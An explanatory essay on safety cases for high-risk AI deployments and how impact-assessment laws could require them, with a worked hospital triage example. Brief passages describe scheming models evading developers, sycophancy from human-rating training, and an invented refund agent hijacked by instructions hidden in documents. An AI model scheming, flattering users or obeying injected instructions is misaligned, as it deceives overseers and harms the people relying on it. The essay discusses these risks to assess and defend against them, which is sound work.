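# Safety cases for high-risk AI deployments, and how impact assessment laws could require them

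## What a safety case is and how it differs from an impact assessment

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use for a stated purpose in a stated setting. The operator of a nuclear plant or an offshore oil platform writes one, and a regulator or another independent reader checks it for flaws. Since about 2024, AI developers and government researchers have been adapting the method to AI, mainly to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. AI laws more often require an impact assessment, in which an organisation describes whom a system may affect, what harm it may do and what the organisation plans to do about it. The contents of the two documents overlap a good deal, but a thorough and honest impact assessment can still leave open whether anyone should use the system.

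### The definition and its parts

Most writers go back to the definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard for defence contractors. Under this standard, a safety case consists of "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". Together, the argument and evidence must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe", but only "for a given application in a given environment". In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketch what the developer of a large AI model might write under each. The sketch makes the parts concrete, though they do not claim it would be sound enough to rely on.

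The scope fixes which system the case covers and under what conditions. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, gives the example of a house brick, which nobody can argue is safe without knowing what someone will do with it. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the scope covers a model of a given size and training, with given safeguards, open to anyone with a free online account. It also has an expiry condition. The developer allows a margin for a year's expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and for a limited amount of further training. Once the model has used up that margin, the developer must write a new case.

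The objective states what "safe enough" means. Absolute safety is impossible, so the author has to name a level of risk and argue that the system stays below it. In the sketch, the yearly probability of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million. It is doubtful that anyone could demonstrate such a figure for a language model, but the objective takes the right form because it describes an outcome. "The design follows the standard" and "we tested it with the best available methods" can be supporting claims in a safety case but not its objective, because they describe a product and a process.

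The argument explains why the evidence is enough to establish the objective, but in practice writers often leave it out. Kelly reviewed a number of industrial safety cases and found many with hundreds of pages of failure tables and almost nothing on how the tables related to safety, so readers had to guess at the reasoning. Kelly observes that an organisation can have a document titled "Safety Case" without having a safety case. The outsourced case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, produced "a large amount of paper", according to Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the review of the aircraft's loss. The sketch for the AI model uses an inability argument: the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, because it crosses none of a list of capability red lines. Writing the argument out lets critics see what to question, namely whether the list is complete and whether each line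 is safely below the point of danger.

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes the argument in a safety case as inductive, meaning that true premises strongly suggest the conclusion without guaranteeing it. ("Assurance case" is the general term, covering security and other properties as well as safety.) For this reason, the Ministry of Defence sets requirements for the evidence, which may be test results, analyses, expert judgement or operating records. Contractors must supply objective evidence where practicable, and diverse evidence, so that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole case. Their engineering work must also be able to find counter-evidence, meaning signs that the system might not meet its safety requirements.

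The contractor writes the safety case to inform a judgement about whether the residual risk is tolerable. Under the ministry's rules, only an accountable person, someone who holds formal responsibility for the risk to life, can make that judgement.

### Who has to prove what

In a safety case, according to Buhl and colleagues, a system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. A missing test therefore weighs against the system. Most ordinary products are presumed safe, so a regulator who wants to stop one has to find the danger first.

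How strictly the presumption applies depends on the law behind it. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996) compares two British regimes. Under the 1984 rules for chemical plants, the regulator never formally approved a safety case but could keep demanding improvements until the information satisfied it. Under the 1992 offshore rules, which Cullen calls "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions", the operator may not lawfully begin operating until the regulator has accepted the case, and faces prosecution for departing from the procedures in it.

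In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to write robust arguments that frontier systems are safe, so nobody can write a full and correct safety case for one. A regulator who strictly applied the burden of proof would therefore have to refuse such systems wherever the potential harm was grave. A voluntary safety case that falls short does not stop the developer from deploying the system, unless the developer has promised not to.

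Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, go further and doubt that much of the frontier AI work should be called safety cases. Safety engineers start a safety case at the design stage and update it until the system is retired. On their reading, AI researchers tend to write one at release and argue mainly that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the tests before release are one step among many. The criticism is a little hard on Buhl, Sett and colleagues, who do describe cases that are started before development and updated throughout. But the weakness is real, because a search that finds no dangerous behaviour supports a claim of safety only to the extent that it would have found such behaviour if it existed.

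### From prescribed designs to stated goals

Safety cases belong to goal-setting law, which states the required result and leaves the means to the operator. The operator must then show that the chosen means achieve that result, because a regulator who has not specified the design needs some other way to judge it. Under a prescriptive rule, the legislator studies an accident and writes the remedy into law. Cullen's model of such a rule is the response to the 1862 disaster at Hartley Colliery, a Northumberland coal mine with a single shaft. The beam of the mine's pumping engine snapped and fell across the shaft, and 204 men were trapped without air and died. Two years later, Parliament required every coal seam to have at least two outlets.

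Safety cases developed in the British nuclear industry. A fire at the Windscale reactor site in 1957 led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Safety cases are usually dated to 1965, but the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated earlier statutes, and reactors have needed a licence since the early 1960s, according to *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the present regulator. The duty to produce a safety case comes from the licence conditions, as *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) explains. Early nuclear cases were narratives about the design. According to Rushby, engineers began to require an explicit argument linking the evidence to the goals in the late 1970s, when they assessed an American reactor design with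 computer-based shutdown functions and found no good way to fit computers into the narrative.

Other industries followed, mostly after disasters. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a toxic release occurred at Seveso in Italy two years later. These accidents led to the British rules of 1984, among other things. On 6 July 1988, the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was a compulsory safety case for every installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Offshore regulations came in 1992 and railway regulations in 1994, and the armed forces wrote the requirement into their contracts.

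Cullen notes that detailed rules go out of date, cannot cover every contingency and may weaken the operator's sense of responsibility. But they tell people exactly what to do, and an inspector can easily spot a breach. Regulators gave up those advantages when they moved to goal-setting, which also depends heavily on the regulator's competence. Wilkinson, who managed offshore safety policy for the Australian government, thought a safety case regime would fail without an expert, independent regulator with real powers.

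Rushby reports that reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the change, though other things changed offshore in those years too. Buhl, Sett and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work in general. In Wilkinson's experience, most of the benefit came from having to do the analysis. Wilkinson gives the example of an operator that, while preparing its case, noticed long runs of pressure-relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing this.

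Air traffic management and military aviation use safety cases, but civil aircraft certification works mainly by prescribed objectives and recognised standards. Writers on AI often list aviation among the industries that rely on safety cases without making this distinction. Kelly cites safety cases for British and Swedish air traffic systems and the Eurofighter, and the Ministry of Defence has an "Air System Safety Case" for military flying. In civil aviation, DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, contains 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and a manufacturer shows that it has met them. The committee behind the standard presumably had an argument for why meeting them makes software trustworthy, but did not write it down. DO-178C mentions an explicit assurance case only as one way to justify an alternative method.

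This approach has an excellent record. Writing in 2015, Rushby knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software, as opposed to faulty requirements for it. So prescribed objectives can work very well when each design resembles the last and the objectives draw on decades of experience. Rushby wants explicit arguments because new kinds of system weaken that link with experience, and AI is a very new kind of system.

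### Safety cases beside other kinds of assessment

Several other documents are useful in AI governance, but people sometimes offer one when the decision requires a safety case.

| Document | Question it answers | Who writes it | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Is this system safe enough for this use in this setting, and why? | The developer or operator | An accountable person or regulator accepts the residual risk or refuses it |
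| Impact assessment | Whom may the system affect, how, and what does the organisation plan to do about it? | Usually the organisation that builds or uses the system, sometimes with outsiders | A record and a plan, sometimes public; in some schemes, an impact level |
| Conformity assessment | Does the product meet the legal requirements for its type? | The provider, with an outside body for some products | The provider may put the product on the EU market |
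| Audit | Do practice and behaviour match the rules or the developer's claims? | An auditor independent of the work | Findings, and corrections where something is wrong |
| Safety framework | How will this company manage severe risks across all its frontier models? | The developer | Thresholds at which the company has said it will add safeguards |

A safety framework is closest to a safety case in subject, and a developer can build a safety case on its framework. Buhl, Sett and colleagues insist that the case must not only record that the company followed its framework but also justify the framework, by explaining why a model below the chosen thresholds is safe enough to release. A conformity assessment, much like DO-178C, leaves it to the people who wrote the requirements to judge whether meeting them makes a system safe enough. Audits vary in scope. The Ministry of Defence has a contractor's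 own auditor check that the contractor carried out its safety plan, while an independent auditor appointed by the ministry may also assess whether the plan was adequate.

Impact assessments also vary, but *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, found that they usually have five components: identifying risks, ranking them, planning mitigations, monitoring, and telling others the results. At the time, Canada's version for government bodies was an online questionnaire with 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation. An impact assessment often covers a wider range of harms than a safety case does, and it may involve affected people whom an engineer would not have consulted. However, none of the five components requires anyone to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The institute warns that identifying and assessing risks does not ensure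 that anyone avoids them.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to sort 20,000 scans a year into urgent and routine. Its impact assessment contains this entry: "Risk: system labels an urgent scan as routine. Mitigation: a radiologist reviews every scan. Remaining risk: low." Assume, for illustration, that 400 of the scans (2%) are urgent and the system mislabels 5% of those, or 20 a year. The same entry could describe a hospital where radiologists catch nine in ten of these errors, leaving 2 patients a year with a dangerous delay, or one where radiologists have come to trust the label and catch only half, leaving 10.

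To turn it into an argument, the hospital would have to claim that the system misses no more than 5% of urgent scans among its own patients, that its radiologists catch at least nine in ten of those misses even when the software labels the scan "routine", and that two delays a year meet a standard it can defend, such as doing better than the present queue. Each claim needs evidence and could turn out to be false. The second would probably be the hardest to support, because testing the software alone cannot show how radiologists behave when they use it.

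### What makes a safety case verifiable

A safety case is verifiable if a competent outsider with the stated access can check each claim against evidence that could show it to be false. "The model is robust" is not verifiable, because no result would contradict it. "Version 3 refused at least 99% of the requests in this test set under these settings" is verifiable if the outsider can obtain version 3, the test set and the settings. A verifiable claim may still be wrong, and if the developer kept no records, outsiders may be unable to verify a claim that is true.

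The older industries ask for much the same thing. The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to record the assumptions, data, judgements and calculations behind a risk estimate so that others can review and reconstruct them. It also expects any independent auditor to have reasonable access to that material. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for nuclear inspectors, lists "verifiable evidence" among the features of an adequate case. Inspectors should also expect the case's author to point out weaknesses in the design and in the case itself.

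Reviewers will sometimes need to check the system itself as well as the documents. Wilkinson reports that inspectors who compared offshore safety cases with the installations quite often found a mismatch. Sometimes the case made a poor platform look good, and sometimes it made a well-run platform look worse than it was. For an AI system, the equivalent check requires access to the model as people use it, with its safeguards running.

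## Defining the system, the setting, the period covered and the acceptable risk

An inspector who compares a safety case with a running system has to know which system the author meant. This is obvious for an oil platform. But an AI model can run inside thousands of different products, and its supplier can replace it overnight, so the author has to state where the system begins and ends, where people will use it and how long the argument holds. The author also has to state how much risk is acceptable.

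### What the scope statement has to fix

Most published test results describe a model, but a hospital or bank deploys a larger system that includes the model. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes an evaluation method, which has not yet been tested, that starts from this "configured system": the model plus its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, memory, safeguards and operating context. The hospital that wants software to sort its scans might write a scope statement like this one, whose entries are invented.

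| What to fix | Example entry | What can go wrong if the entry is vague |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 3.2, which the supplier may not change without the hospital's consent | The supplier swaps the model, and the test results describe software that nobody runs |
| Surrounding software | Two named scanner types, the cut-off score for "urgent", and a link to the reading queue only | Staff move the cut-off, and patients change queues although the model is the same |
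| Safeguards | A radiologist checks every label on the day of the scan | The checks lapse at weekends |
| Users | The 14 radiologists who have completed the training | Temporary staff use the software untrained |
| Permitted uses | Ordering the reading queue for adult chest scans | Staff try it on children |
| Foreseeable misuse | Radiologists skip the check when the label is "routine" | The author assumes perfect discipline |
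| People affected | Everyone in the queue, including patients whose routine scans now wait longer | Harm to a small group disappears in the average |

An outsider could compare each entry with the software and the department. The permitted use needs particular care because nearly everything else depends on it. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the provider should describe a "clear and unambiguous" intended purpose, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. "Supports clinical decisions" would be too vague, since it fits almost any use of the software. Buhl and colleagues point out that if the author rules out a use, the safety case may also have to explain what will stop people from using the system that way.

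Safeguards belong in the scope because the argument usually relies on them, but listing a safeguard does not show that it works. Srivastava would give human review no credit until someone has planted errors in a realistic workload and measured how many the reviewers catch. A reviewer who cannot block or reverse the system's action earns no credit at all.

Even a leading developer can leave the system, setting and scope of a safety case unclear. Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about three months on the case and reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that they could not tell whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails.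 The setting was "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android and Search. It was also unclear whether the case covered an employee misusing a model that was itself scheming. A safety case must settle these points if it supports a decision, though not if it is only a research exercise. The reviewers never established whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or had meant it as research.

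### Why one model needs several cases

Srivastava works through an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Testers hide instructions in the documents it reads, and in 3 of 20 trials it tries to pay out more than its limit, even though its reply to the customer may look correct. A separate check on the company's server rejects all 60 of the excessive refunds that the testers force through the agent. The check does not make the model less susceptible to hidden instructions, so a company that connected the same model straight to its payment system could not use the same safety argument. No argument about refunds would be needed if the model only answered questions.

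The setting also determines who gets hurt. A system that misses 5% of cases at one hospital may miss 8% at another with older patients or different scanners. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that two copies of a system count as the same for a regulator only if they perform the same function, are subject to the same requirements and currently meet those requirements to the same degree. Evidence about one copy then holds for the other. Checking the last condition requires measuring performance at each site, so suppliers cannot test a system once and rely on that result everywhere.

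Much of the work can still be shared. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build cases from modules, so that only the claims and evidence that differ have to be replaced for a new deployment. A supplier could write the modules about the model, and each hospital could write those about its patients and staff. General-purpose models are harder, because the public uses them in more ways than anyone can assess. Buhl and colleagues think that as these models become more capable, developers may have to write cases for particular applications instead of for general release.

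### How a case expires

A safety case can lapse when its period runs out, someone changes the system, or events contradict it. Buhl and colleagues mention two years as a possible period. Their sketch for a frontier model limits further training to a tenth of the computing power used in the original training run. Both figures are illustrative, and a real author would have to justify them. The reviewers of the DeepMind case found no such justification. They were more concerned that the case depends on the model having little situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances), which the developer is working to increase because it makes a product more useful. They wanted the case to include an argument about what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

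When someone changes the system, it would be wasteful to throw all the evidence away and reckless to keep all of it. Srivastava suggests recording, for each piece of evidence, which components it depends on and how strongly. The size of a change then determines what happens to the evidence, with these default settings:

| How strongly the evidence depends on the component | Small patch | Minor change | Major change |
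|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To a relevant degree | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripherally | No effect | No effect | Review |

Suppose the hospital's supplier retrains the model. The measured miss rate is then void, because it depends critically on the model. The evidence that radiologists catch nine errors in ten needs a retest, because the new version may make mistakes on different scans, and those mistakes may be harder to spot. A quick review will probably confirm that the test of the alarm for an overlong queue still holds. If nobody recorded what a piece of evidence depends on, it has to be retested after any update larger than a patch, which gives people a reason to keep the records. The weak point is that whoever wants to ship an update will be tempted to label it minor.

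New tools and new groups of users can invalidate a safety case even if the model stays the same. If the hospital extends the software to children, the old results don't show how well it works for them. The owner may also not know of a change, since, as Lee and colleagues point out, many applications run on another company's language model, which that company may update without notice. A deployer can require a fixed version in the contract, or run the same set of test questions every day and treat an unexplained shift in the answers as a major change.

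### The EU's "substantial modification"

The EU AI Act treats a substantially modified system as a new system, which needs a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or changes the intended purpose. A provider whose system keeps learning after release can avoid a new assessment by setting out the expected changes in advance and staying within them. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the high-risk rules apply from December 2027 for systems classified by their use and from August 2028 for those covered by product safety law.

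It can be unclear whether an ordinary update counts as a substantial change to an AI system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, the change is very likely substantial. Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the software every year on the latest twelve months of applications or lower the shortlist cut-off in the settings, or the vendor might replace the underlying language model. Each of these can change who gets an interview, but it is unclear which would count as substantial. The answer depends largely on what the provider wrote in the first assessment, so providers have an incentive to describe the expected changes broadly. A safety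 case would weaken that incentive, because its author would need evidence for every variation it allows.

Scope is even harder to define when systems are linked. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second, from another vendor, uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its score on newer patients, within a plan it declared in advance. The score becomes more accurate, but the alarm may get worse because its makers tuned it to the old scores. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification, yet the safety case for the alarm has lost part of its basis. Only a scope statement that lists the incoming score as a dependency would reveal this.

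The legal test also covers only changes to the system. In an example of Ferrario's, a respiratory outbreak changes the mix of patients reaching an emergency department, so the software that ranks them no longer fits, even though no one has altered it. The provider then retrains it overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. The provider insists it is still the same system, but the clinicians disagree. Under Ferrario's test, the clinicians are right unless the provider had planned for such changes, because the requirements and probably the performance have changed. Read literally, the test would count any measurable change in performance as creating a new system, so it can't be used without stated tolerances.

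CERRE wants to keep routine updates outside the regime because providers might otherwise delay improvements. The argument is reasonable, though Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are among the members that gave support or input to the series, would benefit from this exclusion. Because small updates can add up, CERRE also proposes checking periodically whether together they amount to a substantial one. Srivastava's table has the same gap, and Srivastava leaves each organisation to set its own limit on accumulated changes.

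### Keeping a case up to date

Researchers working on continuously updated safety cases want to make revising the case part of running the system. Lee and colleagues propose that, for each update, the owner argue that the system "remains acceptably safe". The owner would support this claim with a controlled release process, a comparison with the previous version, and indicators that stay within limits declared beforehand. The comparison requires only that the new version show no statistically significant worsening. This is too weak, because a small test will usually miss a real difference. Comparing each version only with the last also lets small losses accumulate. If every update can lower accuracy by half a percentage point, ten updates can lower it by five. The owner should also compare each new version with the one in the original case.

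Some of this is in use or under trial. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations run machine learning in practice, describes an automotive system called SMIRK, whose safety case includes a monitor for inputs unlike its training data. The review also covers work that links monitoring to certification, so that changed conditions prompt a new safety evaluation.

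A monitored indicator needs a trigger value and a stated response, and it has to measure the risk it is meant to track. The hospital might count the errors its radiologists catch. If they used to catch nine in ten of the 20 yearly errors, then grow complacent and catch only half, the number of patients with a dangerous delay rises from 2 to 10 a year. But the count of caught errors falls from 18 to 10, which looks like an improvement. A better indicator is the share of deliberately planted errors they catch. The hospital could expect 90% and commit to reading all scans in order of arrival if the figure drops below 85% in any month.

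Incidents should trigger a review regardless of the indicators. When serious harm occurs, Srivastava's default response is to stop the system until someone has reviewed it, while repeated near misses lead to repairs. For a frontier model, Buhl and colleagues suggest that a new jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, could trigger a review. A serious error at one hospital is also a reason for every other hospital running the same version to review the system. In Srivastava's scheme, a route to harm that nobody monitors stays unresolved, however long it goes without reported problems.

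### Ways to say "safe enough"

#### Numerical limits

*Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), from the British nuclear regulator ONR, gives two risk figures for each kind of harm. A new plant should at least meet the basic safety level, and inspectors need not press for further improvements once it meets the much stricter basic safety objective. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the level is one in 100,000 a year and the objective is one in ten million a year. The illustrative AI threshold from Buhl and colleagues is also one in ten million a year, but for an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

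For large aircraft, a failure that would be catastrophic may occur on average no more than once in a billion flight hours, according to the training company Sofema (2024). Regulators derived this limit from accident records. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore set a target of one in ten million flight hours for all system failures together, and divided it among an assumed hundred possible catastrophic failures. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes from which to derive a limit.

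Aircraft makers do not demonstrate such small numbers by flying, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. They assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however unlikely, and design the aircraft so that the failure is not catastrophic. Despite the usual objection that nobody can demonstrate the limit, it is useful because it forces makers to design this way. An AI developer could copy the method by placing independent checks around a model, but would have to show that the checks do not all fail on the same input. Working out what test results can prove about a limit is a separate and difficult problem.

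#### As low as reasonably practicable

Under this British standard, an operator must take every further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test comes from a 1949 judgment of the English Court of Appeal, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Decades later, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), applied the test to risks between two limits. A risk above the upper limit is intolerable whatever the cost of reducing it, and a risk below the lower limit requires no further precautions. For a member of the public, HSE's usual limits are a one in 10,000 and a one in a million chance of death per year.

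Suppose having a second radiologist read the 1,000 scans nearest the cut-off would cost £20,000 a year and prevent one of the hospital's two yearly delays. The hospital would struggle to call that cost grossly disproportionate. Spending £400,000 on a second reading of all 20,000 scans to prevent the other delay might well be grossly disproportionate.

Critics find the standard vague, and it does let the operator be the first to weigh cost against safety. The reply is that the operator must show its reasoning and that the upper limit still applies. I think a different problem is more serious for AI.

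 In a mature industry, operators and inspectors mostly judge what is practicable by established good practice, and frontier AI has little of that yet.

The standard is also weaker than its reputation suggests on societal risk, meaning the risk of one accident killing many people. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, for sites that handle dangerous chemicals, states a policy of not enforcing reductions in risk that is purely societal, as opposed to the risk to any one person. Fears about frontier AI mostly concern societal risk, so a law that borrowed the standard would have to cover it explicitly.

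In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) interprets the Act as applying the same standard when it requires providers to reduce residual risk to an acceptable level. However, the Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", a phrase that does not mention cost.

#### Comparison with people or current practice

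Developers of self-driving cars often aim to be at least as safe as a human driver, a comparison that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses. This comparison is appealing because it measures a system against what would happen without it. If a hospital rejects AI software, for example, its patients go back to the existing queue.

Comparing an AI system with the process it replaces is less informative if that process was never properly validated, and Lee and colleagues concede that many existing systems and human workflows were not. In their case study, a government office replaced one of two human reviewers of tenders with a language model. On 200 synthetic tenders, the human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the mixed pairs 2.8%, a difference of less than one tender. These rates don't show how often the reviewers were right, since two reviewers can agree on the wrong answer.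 The result was within the study's tolerance of 5%, but that tolerance is larger than the whole human rate, so the mixed pairs could have been much less consistent and still passed.

Where no correct answer exists, consistency is worth measuring because it is one of the few things anyone can measure, but a claim that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" needs more evidence than that. Averages can also hide a change in the kind of error. Human reviewers make scattered mistakes, while one model may repeat the same mistake in every office that uses it.

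#### Marginal risk

A developer may argue instead that a release adds little to what existing models make possible. Lee and colleagues give the example of a new language model that its developer considers safe because it does as well as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks. They use "marginal" both for this kind of comparison and for comparisons with human work, such as the tender study. The developer's argument has some force, since withholding a model prevents little harm if anyone can get the same help elsewhere.

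But the existing models may never have been shown to be safe, and each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If five successive releases each raise the risk by 10% over the models already available, each adds little, but together they raise it by 61%. A developer can reasonably answer that it controls only its own release, which is a reason for a regulator to fix the baseline at a particular date or cap the total risk. A developer can use marginal risk to judge whether holding back a release would help, but not to establish that the resulting level of risk is acceptable.

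### Harms to rights, and who sets the criterion

Deaths and delays can be counted and compared with a limit, but there is no agreed tolerable rate of discrimination or loss of privacy. Teichmann notes that the AI Act sets no numerical thresholds for either.

An overall limit can conceal a higher miss rate for one group. Suppose that the software misses 12 of the hospital's 320 urgent scans from a majority group and 8 of its 80 from a minority. The overall miss rate is 5%, as promised, but the rate is under 4% for the majority and 10% for the minority. Requiring equal rates would not be enough, since the hospital could comply by missing more scans from the majority. A maximum miss rate for every group avoids that, though the hospital will have few cases from which to measure the rate for small groups.

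Some harms should not enter the calculation of acceptable risk. In Srivastava's method, an organisation cannot trade a categorical prohibition against business benefit or convert a loss of dignity into money, and it may not deploy a system while it is unresolved whether the system respects the prohibition. This approach suits unlawful discrimination, which the law forbids outright. However, any statistical system will produce some difference between groups, and not every difference is unlawful. A workable safety case would therefore set the size of difference at which the deployer must investigate and, if it finds no lawful explanation, stop using the system. The author should not present this threshold as a permitted amount of discrimination.

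Somebody has to choose all these figures. Buhl and colleagues write that under regulation, the regulator typically sets the objectives, and that where developers choose their own, reviewers should assess the choice. DeepMind researchers have written that society, not the company, should decide which harms are severe. The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro then did not define "severe harm", so its reviewers had to supply their own definition, which was losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. DeepMind is right that a company has no special authority to decide this, but reviewers cannot check a case that states no criterion. Until a public body sets one, the author has to state a provisional criterion and say who approved it.

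Teichmann expects developers, standards bodies and regulators to share the work under the AI Act, and stresses that weighing benefits against rights takes political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis. Engineers can report how many urgent scans the software would miss at each cut-off, but neither they nor a supplier who profits from the sale has any particular standing to decide how many missed patients are acceptable in exchange for a shorter queue. Whoever decides should do so before the tests. Srivastava accepts a measured rate as support for a claim only if someone set the threshold beforehand. For serious harms, Srivastava also requires that the person who authorises the system be neither its evaluator nor its business owner.

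## Building the argument from hazards to evidence

After fixing the scope and the criterion, the safety case author can begin the argument. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) sets out a method that works from hazards to evidence, rather than starting with existing test results and looking for claims that fit them. The safety case author treats each claim as a proposal and tries to refute it before relying on it.

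The following example and its figures are invented. A public hospital wants software to rank adult emergency patients by urgency. Its emergency department sees 60,000 adults a year, and 3,000 of them are critical, meaning a doctor should see them within ten minutes. At present, a triage nurse ranks patients alone and puts 4% of the critical ones, or 120 a year, too low in the queue. With the software, the nurse enters symptoms and vital signs, the software proposes one of five urgency levels, and the nurse confirms or raises it.

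The hospital's board set the acceptance criterion before any tests. After the nurse's check, at most 3% of critical patients may still be too low in the queue, and at most 4% in any named group, such as women, people over 75 or people who need an interpreter. Critical patients at the right level must also reach a doctor within ten minutes as often as they do now.

### Hazards, paths to harm and safeguards

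The hospital starts a hazard log, a running list of system states and behaviours that could lead to harm. For each hazard, staff trace the steps that would have to follow before a patient was harmed, because each step is a place to put a safeguard.

| Hazard | Path to harm | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| H1. The software ranks a critical patient too low | The nurse accepts the level and the patient waits | A nurse checks every level before the patient joins the queue |
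| H2. The software errs more often for one group | That group waits longer while the average looks good | A separate error limit for each named group |
| H3. The software ranks too many people as critical | Critical patients wait behind people who could have waited | A senior doctor reorders the top level when it is crowded |
| H4. The software stops working | New arrivals have no place in the queue | An alarm, and ranking by hand |

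Feakins and colleagues explain that safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard before they settle for reducing it. The hospital gave nurses no button for lowering a patient's level, which eliminated the hazard of a nurse wrongly moving a critical patient down. But safeguards can create new hazards. If nurses can only raise levels, the top of the queue fills up, which makes H3 worse. In a similar example from Feakins and colleagues, training a language model on human ratings makes harmful answers rarer but can also make the model sycophantic, so that it tells users what they want to hear. Someone then has to accept the extra risk or add another safeguard.

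No one can be certain that a hazard log is complete. Hawkins describes an insulin pump whose log lists three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Reports from earlier pumps then reveal a fourth, allergic reactions to the pump's materials. The problem is worse for AI because, as Lee and colleagues point out, developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. Testers and users therefore have to keep adding to the log.

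Anyone writing a safety case for frontier AI also has to decide how bad an outcome must be before they log its cause. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, an early and influential proposal, cover only catastrophes on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the model could do that much harm with it. It seems more sensible to log the fault early and base the amount of work spent on it on its estimated severity.

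### The top claim and its breakdown

Hawkins builds the argument with six steps devised by Kelly, which also appear in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). The writer of the safety case states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy for supporting it, states the assumptions behind that strategy, and writes the sub-claims it requires. The writer repeats these five steps for each sub-claim until evidence can support it directly, then attaches that evidence as the sixth step.

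Because the objective has to describe an outcome, a safeguard cannot serve as the top claim. SCSC's example of the mistake is "Interlocks fitted to machinery". The hospital would make it by claiming that a nurse checks every level, which could be true even if nurses never caught an error. Its actual argument, again with invented results, is this:

| Label | Claim, assumption or defeater | Evidence or status |
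|---|---|---|
| Top claim | For the next 12 months, version 2.1 of the software, with a nurse checking every level, is safe enough to rank adult emergency patients at this hospital, by the board's criterion | C1 to C5 |
| C1 | The software ranks at most 6% of critical patients too low | E1: it ranked 52 of 1,000 past critical patients too low (5.2%) |
| C2 | That figure is at most 8% in every named group | E2: the worst result in the same test was 4 of 60 people who needed an interpreter (6.7%) |
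| C3 | Nurses do not over-rely on the software: in every named group, they correct at least half of the levels that are too low | E3: in simulated shifts, nurses corrected 124 of 200 planted errors (62%), and at least 55% in every group |
| C4 | Critical patients at the right level see a doctor within ten minutes at least as often as now | E4: in a replay of last year's arrivals and staffing, 91% did, against 90% now |
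| C5 | If the software fails, nurses rank patients by hand within five minutes | E5: logs of 30 forced shutdowns and records of 12 unannounced drills |
| A1 | Next year's patients will resemble last year's | Assumption, which the hospital checks every month |
| D1 | E1 used complete records, but nurses on busy nights leave fields blank | Resolved |
| D2 | The software may miss the same patients that nurses miss | Open |

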